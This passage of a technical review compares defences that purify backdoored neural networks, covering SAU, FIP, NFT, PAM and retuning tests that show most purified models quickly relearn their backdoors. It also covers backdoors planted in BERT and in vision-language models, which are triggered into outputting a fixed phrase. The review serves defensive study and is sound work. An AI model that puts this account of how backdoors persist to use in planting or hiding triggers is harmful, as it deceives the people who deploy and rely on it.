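The method, SAU, searches for shared examples and trains the network to classify them correctly, or at least differently from the backdoored network. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training against the Blend attack left an ASR of 38.03 per cent and a clean accuracy of 46.39 per cent. SAU reduced the ASR to 0.02 per cent with a clean accuracy of 51.47 per cent, so the tighter bound led to a much better defence.

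However, a defender can't compute R_sub exactly. SAU searches for the worst perturbation of each image in only five gradient steps. If it misses that perturbation, the measured risk is too low to serve as an upper bound. Wei and colleagues also replace error counts with smooth losses. Because they don't know the trigger or its target, they treat every image as one on which the trigger worked.

The condition on S also matters in practice, though it doesn't account for every result. SAU removed WaNet's backdoor on CIFAR-10, where the attack's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.172, within the limit of 0.2, but failed on Tiny-ImageNet, where the average was 0.348. A white BadNets patch changes any pixel darker than 0.8 by more than 0.2, so it falls outside S for most images, yet SAU reduced its ASR on Tiny-ImageNet to 0.53 per cent.

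Tightening the bound also has a drawback that Wei and colleagues don't discuss. R_adv limits every kind of error on triggered images, while R_sub allows the purified network to replace one wrong class with another. In the main test on Tiny-ImageNet, SAU reduced Blend's ASR to 0.06 per cent, but the label correction rate was only 25.27 per cent, about half the clean accuracy of 50.30 per cent.

### Backdoors and sharp minima

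In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), who also developed NFT, propose a different explanation of why fine-tuning can remove backdoors. They argue that backdoored networks end training at sharper minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. They measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. On CIFAR-10, it was much higher at the end of training in networks poisoned by four different attacks than in an unpoisoned network.

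Their theorem concerns how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the weights change. Let L_c be the limit on that rate for clean examples and L_b the limit for poisoned ones. The theorem states that the backdoored network's loss over all training examples, with their true labels, has the limit L_b, and that L_c < L_b. Since an average of gradients can't change faster than the fastest of them, the first part follows from the second. Karim and colleagues then use the fact that curvature can't exceed this limit:

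λ_max(H) ≤ L_b for the backdoored network, and λ_max(H) ≤ L_c for a clean one

The theorem doesn't prove that backdoored networks have sharper minima, because a network with a higher upper limit on curvature can still have lower curvature at the weights where training stops. The inequality L_c < L_b also needs a further fact about poisoned examples, since the theorem's stated conditions are the same for clean and poisoned examples. The evidence for sharper minima is therefore the measured eigenvalues, which show only that sharpness and backdoors occurred together.

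Flattening the loss does not necessarily remove a backdoor either. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights in any filter that feeds into it. Multiplying those weights by 10 therefore cuts the curvature with respect to them by a factor of 100 but leaves the backdoor working as before.

The method, FIP, fine-tunes the network to minimise

L(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σᵢ F̄ᵢᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

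F is the Fisher information matrix. Its trace, Tr(F), is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to the true label. It is used in place of sharpness because λ_max(H) ≤ Tr(H) ≈ Tr(F). The inequality requires that H has no negative eigenvalues, and the approximation requires that the network's probabilities match the actual labels well. The last term keeps weights that matter for clean images close to their starting values θ̄ᵢ, with each weight's importance F̄ᵢᵢ measured once at the start.

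A defender computes all of this from clean images. In the linear model, the gradient with respect to w is zero for every clean image, so neither penalty depends on w. Like NFT, FIP can affect the backdoor only by changing weights that clean images also use. The fast version of FIP factorises each layer's weight matrix and trains only its singular values. For a layer with 256 filters of size 5×5 over 128 input channels, it trains 256 numbers instead of 819,200. NFT would also train 256 masks for that layer.

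The results are also very close. On CIFAR-10, FIP reduced ASR by an average of 95.86 points over 14 attacks and accuracy by 2.28 points, compared with 95.56 and 1.81 for NFT. On ImageNet, FIP reduced them by 95.44 and 2.40 points, and NFT by 94.03 and 2.84. These differences are too small to favour either method, since FT-SAM's average reduction in ASR on CIFAR-10 differs by 1.7 points between the two papers. We therefore can't tell from FIP's success whether smoothness or the MixUp bound is the better explanation.

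### Complete unlearning as a kind of forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose earlier skills when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, ask how a defender could use it to erase a backdoor. They describe the model's history as three tasks in sequence: clean training, backdoor training and repair. Let f_c, f_b and f_u be the model after each task, with weights θ_c, θ_b and θ_u. The repair is complete if

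f_u(x) = f_c(x) for every clean input and every triggered input x

This is a much stricter standard than a low ASR. The purified model's output on triggered images has to match a never-poisoned model's exactly, including any mistakes the trigger causes by obscuring the picture. The definition therefore sets the fair target for the label correction rate, which is the rate a never-poisoned model would achieve on the same images.

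To find out which repairs can achieve this, Zhu and colleagues assume that the network's output is linear in its weights:

f_u(x) − f_b(x) = ∇f(x)·(θ_u − θ_b)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and it stays fixed throughout training. This is the "neural tangent kernel" approximation, which is accurate for extremely wide networks whose weights barely move. They also assume that the backdoor task is orthogonal to the clean one, so that ∇f(x)·(θ_b − θ_c) = 0 for every clean image. Their proposition is that every repair example x_u should satisfy

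∇f(x_u) ∥ (θ_b − θ_c) and ∇f(x_u) ⟂ (θ_c − θ_init)

where θ_init are the weights before any training. Training on a repair example should move the weights back along the line that the backdoor moved them, and leave alone the directions that clean training used.

The main step of the proof considers a triggered image x. Complete unlearning requires

∇f(x)·[ (θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c) ] = 0

From this, Zhu and colleagues conclude that θ_u − θ_b = −(θ_b − θ_c), so the repair has to reverse the backdoor's weight changes exactly. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. A product of zero means only that the two changes cancel in their effect on x, and a complete repair could also change weights that affect neither clean nor triggered images.

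The same linear setting does give a weaker condition that is necessary. For every triggered image x_b whose output has to change, at least one repair example must satisfy

∇f(x_u)·∇f(x_b) ≠ 0

Gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients of the repair examples. If these gradients are all orthogonal to the gradient at x_b, training cannot change the output at x_b.

Zhu and colleagues based a defence, BI-BAU, on their condition. It searches for adversarial examples that push the network's internal features in the backdoor's direction while preserving the picture's content. Over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the version that doesn't need to know the target class left an average ASR of 1.41 per cent and lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. In the same comparison, SAU left the SIG attack with an ASR of 35.22 per cent, whereas SAU's designers reported 1.67 per cent in their own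 test.

They also tried attacks that make the backdoor's features overlap with those of the target class, which violates the orthogonality assumption. BI-BAU still reduced ASR to an average of 5.95 per cent, but accuracy dropped by 17.6 points. When clean and backdoor behaviour share the same directions, removing the backdoor also damages the clean behaviour.

### Could MixUp on clean images meet this condition?

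Neither Zhu and colleagues nor the NFT paper addresses this question, so the answer here is an inference from their results.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the backdoor's direction is orthogonal to every clean gradient. If the model is linear in the image, MixUp can't move the weights along that direction, because the gradient at a blend of two clean images is the same blend of their gradients, and so is also orthogonal to it.

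A deep network isn't linear in the image, even if its output is roughly linear in the weights. Blends can therefore have gradients that aren't combinations of clean images' gradients, and some may point partly along the backdoor's direction. There is no reason to expect a large effect unless the blends resemble the trigger, as they do for Blend and Refool. A second proposition by Zhu and colleagues supports this doubt. They argue that the clean model should label a repair example correctly, but the backdoored model should assign it to the target class. A backdoored network will assign few blends of frogs and trucks to "aeroplane". MixUp also doesn't meet the orthogonality requirement, since training on blends of clean images mostly moves the weights in directions that clean training used.

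Learned masks align the weight updates better with the backdoor's direction. The neuron in the earlier worked example has a weight of 1 for smooth areas and 5 for the checkerboard. If its weights would have been 1 and 0 without the backdoor, then the backdoor moved them along (0, 5). For a clean picture with inputs (2, 0), the gradient with respect to the weights points along (2, 0), at a right angle to the backdoor's direction. Lowering the mask moves the weights along the line through (1, 5), which is almost parallel to the backdoor's direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Because NFT's masks can't rise above 1, this movement also has the right sign to undo the backdoor's change.

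This works well only for neurons where the trigger's weights dominate. If the weights were 5 for smooth areas and 1 for the checkerboard, the cosine would be 0.20, and lowering the mask would mainly weaken the response to clean features. Even when the trigger's weights dominate, the change isn't orthogonal to the clean task, and it happens only if the MixUp loss lowers that mask. In some neurons, MixUp with masks can therefore come close to the alignment that Zhu and colleagues require, but it can't be expected to satisfy both of their requirements.

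Researchers could test this by training a clean network (θ_c), adding a backdoor through further training (θ_b), repairing the result with NFT (θ_u) and measuring the cosine between θ_u − θ_b and θ_b − θ_c. A value of −1 would mean that the repair moved the weights in exactly the opposite direction to the backdoor. The repair would have restored the clean weights only if the two changes were also equally long. Repeating the measurement with MixUp and all weights free to change would show whether the masks cause the alignment.

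The five results differ in what they bound or, in the last case, require to be zero.

| Result | Quantity | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Convex fine-tuning (Li and colleagues) | Distance between the weights and the clean optimum | Strongly convex loss; clean data from the original distribution |
| DP-InstaHide (Borgnia and colleagues) | Influence of each training image | Blending and noise during training on the poisoned data |
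| SAU (Wei and colleagues) | Attack success rate, a loss that counts errors | Trigger within the chosen set of perturbations; exact search |
| FIP (Karim and colleagues) | Curvature of the loss | Gradients that can change faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones |
| Complete unlearning (Zhu and colleagues) | Forgetting, measured as the change in outputs from the clean model | Output linear in the weights; backdoor orthogonal to the clean task |

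## Whether a purified model still contains the backdoor

A purified model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) but still contain remnants of the backdoor in its weights. Such a model does not meet Zhu and colleagues' definition of complete unlearning. Researchers have tested for remnants by measuring how quickly a purified model relearns its backdoor.

### The retuning test

Min and colleagues train a purified model for five more epochs on a small set of images, nearly all of them clean. For CIFAR-10, the set contains 1,000 images, of which 5 are poisoned for BadNets, 1 for Blend, 10 for ISSBA and 2 for LC, a clean-label attack. Planting the backdoors had taken about 2,500 poisoned images.

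The test assumes that so few examples can't teach a backdoor to a network that has never had one. If ASR jumps anyway, the network must have kept something from its earlier training. The assumption holds only for a very small number of examples. With 10 BadNets images instead of 5, even a never-poisoned network's ASR would rise significantly. The test therefore measures a difference in learning speed and needs a never-poisoned network for comparison.

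Min and colleagues tested the defences ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, Feature Shift Tuning (FST) and BTI-DBF. FST fine-tunes a network so that its internal features move away from those related to the backdoor. BTI-DBF synthesises triggers and trains the network to ignore them. For exact purification, the best case, the researchers put the real trigger on a tenth of the defender's clean images, kept the true labels and fine-tuned for 20 epochs.

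The table gives averages over the four attacks on a ResNet-18, with 5 per cent of the original CIFAR-10 training data poisoned.

| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning | Range after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2–8.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4–4.9% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9–100% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0–100% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2–100% |
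| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5–100% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6–100% |

Across their experiments, Min and colleagues found an average recovery of about 82 per cent for ANP and 85 per cent for FST. Before retuning, FST's ASR was as low as the never-poisoned network's, so a low ASR did not indicate what retuning would restore.

Relearning is common but not inevitable. On a ResNet-50 purified with I-BAU, retuning brought the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets back to only 17.9 per cent. When the attacker had poisoned 1 per cent of the data, ANP removed Blend so well that its ASR after retuning was just 0.8 per cent, below the 2.8 per cent of the never-poisoned network. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't test whether a purified model will relearn the backdoor.

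The never-poisoned network is a better standard of comparison than exact purification. After retuning with Blend, the ASR was 4.9 per cent for exact purification and 8.1 per cent for the never-poisoned network. Training a network to ignore a trigger may make the trigger harder to relearn, so exact purification's low figures don't prove that it erased the backdoor.

### Distance from the backdoored model

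To explain why most purified models relearn so quickly, Min and colleagues mixed the weights W₀ of each backdoored network with the weights W₁ of its purified version:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The interpolated network's weights change linearly from those of the backdoored network at t = 0 to those of the purified network at t = 1. After exact purification, ASR stayed at 2 per cent or less until the backdoored weights made up over 80 per cent of the mix. After the other defences, ASR tended to exceed 20 per cent once the backdoored weights made up more than half.

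Min and colleagues also interpolated between the weights of exactly purified networks and those of networks from the other defences, and the backdoor stayed inactive at every point. They conclude that all the purified networks lie in the same region of weight space, but that most defences leave the weights too close to the backdoored network. A short training run with a few poisoned images can then move them back.

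*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes a similar problem with plain fine-tuning. The loss on clean images fell steadily along the line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned weights, but the network often stayed in a "backdoor region" where the trigger still worked. Moving the weights further from the backdoored ones weakened the backdoor while preserving clean performance. The experiment used all the available clean images, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

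### Path-Aware Minimization

These observations link distance to relearning without proving that one causes the other. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the remedy that Min and colleagues propose, tests the link by pushing the network further away. It minimises the average of

ℓ( y, f( x; W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖ ) )

over clean images and images with synthesised triggers, all with their true labels. At each update, PAM takes a step of length ρ from the current weights W towards the backdoored weights W₀, computes the gradient there, and applies it to W. If W is at a distance of 2 from W₀ and ρ is 0.5, PAM computes the gradient a quarter of the way back. The network thus has to classify the images correctly even with weights closer to the backdoored ones. (At the first update W equals W₀ and the formula has no value, so an implementation has to begin with some other step.)

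| Setting (5% poisoning) | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning | Accuracy lost to PAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 1.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 1.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 1.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.3 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.6% | 7.5% | 4.9 points |

Min and colleagues say the average after retuning was below 4.5 per cent on all three datasets, but their Tiny-ImageNet results contradict this. ISSBA returned to 14.3 per cent on that dataset. PAM still held up far better than the five earlier defences.

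Two further experiments support their explanation. Against Blend, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after retuning from 33.3 to 0.3 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 94.0 to 92.0 per cent. They also trained on the same kind of synthesised triggers with FT-SAM, which steps in the direction that raises the loss most instead of towards the backdoored weights. After retuning, the ASR of all four backdoors returned to at least 92 per cent, so the direction of the step seems to matter.

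PAM has two drawbacks for a defender who wants to avoid guessing the trigger. It relies on triggers synthesised by BTI-DBF. Min and colleagues also varied ρ by attack on CIFAR-10, using 0.9 for BadNets and LC and 0.5 for Blend and ISSBA. A defender doesn't know which attack was used, but Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ to keep clean accuracy, which any defender can measure, above a set level.

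### Retuning in another team's tests

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with ten attacks on a ResNet-18, using one to five poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Their averages include cases where the defence had failed before retuning began. ANP, for example, had left one clean-label attack with an ASR of 97.5 per cent. The last column of the table therefore averages the individual results only for attacks that each defence had first brought below 10 per cent ASR.

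| Defence | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning | After retuning, successful repairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% (10 attacks) |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 3.9% | 12.5% | 11.8% (9) |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 44.9% (7) |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 34.9% (6) |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% | 34.9% (6) |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 62.6% (5) |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 77.4% (7) |

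PAM did much worse here than in tests by its designers, Min and colleagues. After PAM, the attack success rate for BadNets returned to 58.1 per cent, compared with the 1.5 per cent they had measured at the same original poisoning rate of 10 per cent. Zhu and colleagues blame PAM's synthesised triggers, which they consider unreliable when clean and backdoor features overlap. That would fit Refool, whose success rate returned to 82.5 per cent, but it hardly explains the BadNets result.

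The two results for ANP on BadNets differ even more, and in the opposite direction. Retuning raised the attack success rate to 100 per cent in the tests by Min and colleagues, but to only 3.6 per cent in those by Zhu and colleagues. ANP may have pruned far more of the network in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where it lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 0.4 points in Min and colleagues' tests. The retuning sets may also have differed. Zhu and colleagues give the number of added clean images as 0.02 per cent of the training set, which would be ten images, but this could be an error for 2 per cent.

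Even training on the real trigger didn't always prevent relearning. Refool's success rate rose from 2.6 to 70.8 per cent, and ISSBA's from 0 to 26.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues say that clean models resist retuning, but their main comparison doesn't include a network that was never poisoned. Without that result for Refool, it's hard to tell whether part of the backdoor survived or whether two examples can teach any network to respond to reflections.

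They also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely a purified network's backdoor-related activity resembles that of the backdoored network. For BadNets, the score was 0.17 after SAU and 0.62 after ANP, which suggests that ANP left more of the backdoor behind. Yet retuning restored the backdoor to 96.9 per cent after SAU and only 3.6 per cent after ANP. The two tests evidently measure different things, so neither is enough on its own to determine whether a model still contains a backdoor.

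### What this implies for Neural mask Fine-Tuning

Min and colleagues didn't test NFT, so any conclusion about how it would fare is an untested inference from its design.

NFT's masks are always above zero and don't change the direction of each neuron's weights, so dividing the masked weights by the mask restores the originals, apart from rounding. In the seventeenth and last convolutional layer of PreActResNet-18, the smallest allowed mask value is about 0.00016, so restoring the weights could mean multiplying them by as much as 6,000. This still works because ordinary floating-point numbers store such small weights with almost the same relative precision. A mask of exactly 0 would erase the original weights. Retuning after NFT would need to restore only the strength of each neuron's response.

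Masks also limit how far NFT can move from the backdoored model. On the line between the backdoored and purified weights, a neuron's mask is

m(t) = 1 − t(1 − m)

In the worked example, a mask of 0.3 disabled the backdoor by keeping the neuron's output for the triggered frog below 4 points. Halfway back to the original model (t = 0.5), the mask is 0.65 and the output is 0.65 × 7 − 0.5 = 4.05 points, so the backdoor works again. Even with a purified mask of 0, the backdoor would work whenever t was below 0.36. Fine-tuning the weights could instead make the neuron's checkerboard weight negative. If that weight went from 5 to −20, the backdoor would return only when t fell below 0.1.

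Training may not reverse a mask quickly, even if the mask is easy to reverse in theory. In the example, a mask of 0.07 silences the neuron, so retuning on the triggered frog gives the neuron's weights no gradient. Very low masks in deep layers might therefore slow relearning. Batch normalisation could speed it up, because recomputing the mean and variance during retuning may cancel some of the masks.

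Permanently deleting neurons isn't enough either. ANP sets some masks to 0, yet most backdoors in the models it purified returned in tests by Min and colleagues, presumably through neurons it had kept. NFT's positive masks are therefore an additional reason to expect relearning rather than the main one.

The stronger reason to suspect that the backdoor survives is that Karim and colleagues designed NFT to keep the purified model close to the backdoored one. Min and colleagues identify this closeness as the cause of fast relearning. NFT trains only masks and penalises changes to them. Training only masks may do more to keep the models close, since the published penalty is very weak in the standard setting.

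An experiment on BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues' defence, bears on the same trade-off. They started with adversarial training and added two groups of terms to its objective. One group protects clean accuracy and includes a penalty for moving weights that matter to clean images away from their backdoored values. The other targets the backdoor and includes a reward for moving weights away from their backdoored values. The table shows averages over four attacks.

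| Training objective | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 5.3% | 65.7% |
| With the accuracy terms | 87.1% | 10.2% | 74.6% |
| With the backdoor terms | 80.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| With both | 84.2% | 1.6% | 5.5% |

Each group contains two terms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. But it suggests that backdoor removal can last despite a penalty on distance if something else pushes the network away from its backdoor. NFT has the penalty, but its only push comes from the MixUp loss on clean images.

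Networks purified with FT-SAM relearned their backdoors quickly, even though FT-SAM can change every weight, so networks purified with NFT probably would too. Retuning an NFT-purified network would test this. The test should also include a never-poisoned network, both with and without NFT, because the masks could change how fast a network learns.

### When a low attack success rate may be enough

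In the retuning test, the attacker can feed the purified model poisoned training images, which many real attackers can't do. Nobody can do it if the owner deploys the purified model and never trains it again. That owner's immediate concern is whether the original trigger still works, which attack success rate (ASR) measures directly.

Fast relearning may also help an attacker less than the table of retuning results suggests, because someone who can add poisoned images to a model's training data could plant a new backdoor anyway. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the advantage may be as small as needing 5 poisoned images instead of 10, although Min and colleagues don't report how far 10 images would raise the ASR of a network that was never poisoned.

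This reply doesn't fully remove the concern. Researchers have also reactivated backdoors in purified models without access to the weights. Many owners do retrain, because they download a model to adapt it to their own tasks.

Retraining on only clean images can revive a backdoor. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) estimate how much a trigger changes each neuron's output by finding the smallest shift in the network's last internal layer that would send all clean images to one class. They then train the network to resist that shift. They didn't run the retuning test, but they did try pruning neurons based on the same estimates and then fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images.

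The effect of that fine-tuning depended on the dataset. Over six attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered the average ASR from 16.8 to 0.2 per cent, but on traffic signs it raised the average from 35.0 to 58.7 per cent. Pruning had reduced the ASR of the BadNets attack there to 0.3 per cent, and fine-tuning brought it back up to 98.8 per cent. An owner who checked only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement, from 94.5 to 95.1 per cent.

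## Results beyond image classifiers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers that assign one label to each picture. People also download models that locate objects, translate sentences or describe photographs, and fine-tuning and pruning on clean data have worked less reliably on these.

### NFT on object lists, video and point clouds

Karim and colleagues also tested NFT on networks for three other visual tasks. The first network lists the objects in a photograph, which they call object detection even though the network doesn't locate the objects. A combination of ordinary objects, such as a car, a person and a truck in the same picture, triggers its backdoor. The second recognises actions in video clips using every fifth frame, and the third classifies point clouds, which represent a solid object as a set of points in space.

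The last column gives mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100, for object lists and clean accuracy for the other tasks.

| Test | ASR before | ASR after NFT | Lowest ASR of a rival | Clean performance before / after NFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object lists, VOC07 | 86.4% | 17.3% | 19.2% (RNP) | 92.5 / 89.1 |
| Object lists, MS-COCO | 85.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% (RNP) | 88.0 / 85.8 |
| Video, UCF-101 | 81.3% | 13.3% | 15.9% (FT-SAM) | 75.6 / 71.2 |
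| Video, HMDB51 | 80.2% | 9.4% | 10.8% (FT-SAM) | 45.0 / 40.8 |
| Point clouds, interaction trigger | 98.6% | 9.6% | 8.1% (RNP) | 89.1 / 85.7 |
| Point clouds, orientation trigger | 94.7% | 7.5% | 8.2% (FT-SAM) | 89.8 / 85.3 |
| Point clouds, clean-label attack | 66.0% | 19.4% | 18.6% (RNP) | 88.7 / 86.1 |
| Point clouds, added points | 93.8% | 12.6% | 13.1% (FT-SAM) | 91.2 / 87.7 |

NFT had the lowest ASR in six of these eight tests, but its lead was small. On point clouds, its ASR averaged 12.3 per cent, against 12.5 for RNP and 12.6 for FT-SAM, and it kept 0.3 to 1.4 points more accuracy than the other methods. FT-SAM kept slightly more accuracy than NFT on both video datasets.

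NFT left more of each backdoor working than it did for most attacks on CIFAR-10. The object-list trigger resembles that of the composite attack, which NFT also left partly working, probably because the network needs the detectors that recognise the trigger for clean pictures too. The comparison includes no unpoisoned network, so part of the 17 per cent left on object lists may also be ordinary error.

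MixUp transfers easily to video, because a defender can average two frames pixel by pixel. The points in a point cloud have no fixed order, so the defender first has to decide which points to pair. Karim and colleagues don't explain how they paired them.

### Translation and dialogue without MixUp

Karim and colleagues also tested NFT on English–German translation and on a model that writes replies to film dialogue. The attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the data, using either synonyms or rare trigger words such as "bb" and "cf". The defender trained for 10,000 updates on clean text amounting to 10 per cent of the data.

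Words can't be averaged like pixels, so the text version replaces MixUp with either random word deletion or paraphrasing by another model. The theorem about the MixUp loss doesn't cover this version, because its proof depends on weighted averages of inputs and labels. Like the clean images, the defender's sentences contain no trigger for the augmentation to remove.

The results are BLEU scores, which measure how closely an output matches a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. On triggered inputs, a high score means the model reproduces the attacker's text. The results table doesn't label its columns by method, but the order in the other tables suggests that NFT is the last column.

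| Task | Triggered inputs, before / after | Clean inputs, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 99.2 / 3.0 | 27.0 / 26.6 |
| Dialogue | 1.48 / 0.85 | 2.50 / 1.93 |

The repair almost eliminated the translation backdoor with little loss in the clean score, but the three other defences also did well, scoring 6.1 to 8.5 on triggered inputs. As with attack success rate, a low score doesn't show that the outputs are correct. The dialogue result is hard to interpret because the backdoored model scored only 1.48 on triggered inputs before the repair, so there was little attack to remove. The repair also lowered the clean score by almost a quarter.

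### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and classifies the object. A backdoor can make the detector misclassify or miss an object that carries the trigger. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on three detectors in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026). The team had earlier designed IMS, the method with invertible masks. The defender had about 5 per cent of the training data, which was 500 images for Pascal VOC (everyday objects) and 100 for MTSD (traffic signs).

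The table gives medians. "True detections" is the share of triggered objects that the repaired detector finds and classifies correctly, and it covers only the misclassification attacks. "Clean score kept" is the detector's score on clean images after the repair divided by its score before.

| Method | ASR, VOC | True detections, VOC | Clean score kept, VOC | ASR, MTSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.5% | 9.8% | 98.1% | 72.2% |
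| Pruning | 96.7% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 87.0% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 94.7% | 9.2% | 97.2% | 74.7% |
| FT-SAM | 94.8% | 15.6% | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Their own method | 16.3% | 67.6% | 90.0% | 3.7% |

Dunnett and colleagues also varied how much of the detector they pruned. ASR fell below 50 per cent only after they had pruned more than 50 to 70 per cent, depending on the detector. Clean performance had collapsed by then, and the share of true detections didn't improve. A detector that finds almost nothing can't assign the attacker's class to anything, so its ASR falls even if the backdoor remains. For the attack that makes objects disappear, missed objects count as successes for the attacker, and ASR rose steadily with pruning.

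They suggest that fine-tuning struggles partly because a detector's loss adds up errors over many candidate boxes. Most of these contain only background, which dilutes the signal from any one object. Their method therefore picks a single object and searches for a small change inside its box that makes the detector misclassify or miss it. Fine-tuning then adds a penalty for the boxes matched to that object:

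log(1 + exp(τ − s_true)) + log(1 + exp(s_other − τ))

Here s_true is the score of the correct class, s_other is the highest score of any wrong class, and τ is the score a box needs to count as a detection. The first term pushes the correct class's score above τ, and the second pushes every wrong class's score below it. On VOC, adding this penalty cut the median ASR from 49.0 to 16.3 per cent, but on MTSD it raised ASR for the disappearance attack from 13.8 to 25.1 per cent.

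The method runs an adversarial search, which NFT is meant to avoid, and the search takes at least 85 per cent of the computing time. Dunnett and colleagues also chose the size of the allowed change and the weight of the penalty by comparing attack success rates, which a real defender couldn't measure. Even so, the gap between 94.5 and 16.3 per cent is probably too wide for tuning alone to explain.

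### Pruning attention heads in a language model

Language models use attention heads, components that let each word draw information from other words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways to choose which heads to remove when the trigger is unknown. Despite the title, it tests only BERT, a small model by current standards, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

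The HiddenKiller attack rewrites a sentence to open with a subordinate clause ("When …, …"), and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible or of poetry, so neither uses a trigger word. The label flip rate measures the share of negative reviews with the trigger that the model classifies as positive. The table gives means and the reported spread between runs.

| Method | How it chooses heads | Flip rate, syntax | Flip rate, style |
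|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none removed | 41.7 ± 4.0% | 35.4 ± 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | none removed | 33.4 ± 3.9% | 28.2 ± 3.8% |
| Gradient-based | smallest loss gradients on clean data | 31.7 ± 0.9% | 30.3 ± 1.4% |
| Gradient-based with ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty | same, with weights pulled towards 0 | 33.6 ± 1.9% | 31.6 ± 2.9% |
| Layer by layer | lowest variance, more in deep layers | 37.4 ± 0.8% | 33.0 ± 2.4% |
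| Random ensemble | at random, in several copies | 37.5 ± 2.5% | 32.3 ± 4.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | mostly lowest variance, sometimes random | 35.5 ± 2.0% | 28.1 ± 1.5% |
| Bayesian | lowest uncertainty | 37.4 ± 1.4% | 29.5 ± 1.3% |

Gradient-based pruning worked best against the syntactic trigger, and reinforcement learning against the stylistic one. But raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, without any pruning, came within 2 points of the best method in both cases. The ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty, the closest of these methods to learned masks, made the flip rate slightly worse each time. Clean accuracy stayed between 91 and 93 per cent throughout.

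No method brought the flip rate below 28 per cent, although the defender had 60,570 clean training sentences. Some of those flips may not be caused by a backdoor, because a negative review rewritten as scripture is harder to classify. Chapagain and colleagues don't report the rate for a model that was never poisoned, so their results can be used to rank the methods but not to measure how much of each backdoor was left.

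### Removing weight directions from vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. A small adapter converts image features into a form that a language model can process, and owners often fine-tune only this adapter. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by fine-tuning only the adapter with 3,000 training examples. When the trigger appears in a picture, the backdoored model outputs a fixed phrase that the attacker chose.

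Several older defences were tested on LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). CLP removes channels with unusually large weights and needs no data. The figures below are averages over six attacks.

| ASR after | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 82.6% | 95.6% | 51.2% | 16.9% |
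| Fine-Pruning | 26.9% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 51.9% |
| ANP | 53.4% | 53.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| CLP | 32.0% | 49.8% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In image captioning with LLaVA, fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples left the attack success rate (ASR) above 83 per cent for five of the six attacks. Fine-tuning gave much lower ASRs in question answering with Qwen3-VL, but it also damaged the model. Against Blend, for example, ASR fell to 0.20 per cent, but the score on clean questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66. The model still answered well only in the VLOOD test, where ASR remained at 93.95 per cent.

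The ANP results probably understate how well the method works, because Yang and colleagues let it perturb weights by only 0.012. The default in the original work on image classifiers was 0.4.

OrthoPurify, their own method, relies on the public weights W_pre from before the fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, it works in four steps:

1. Subtract the public weights from the suspect ones to get the suspect update, ΔW = W_bd − W_pre.
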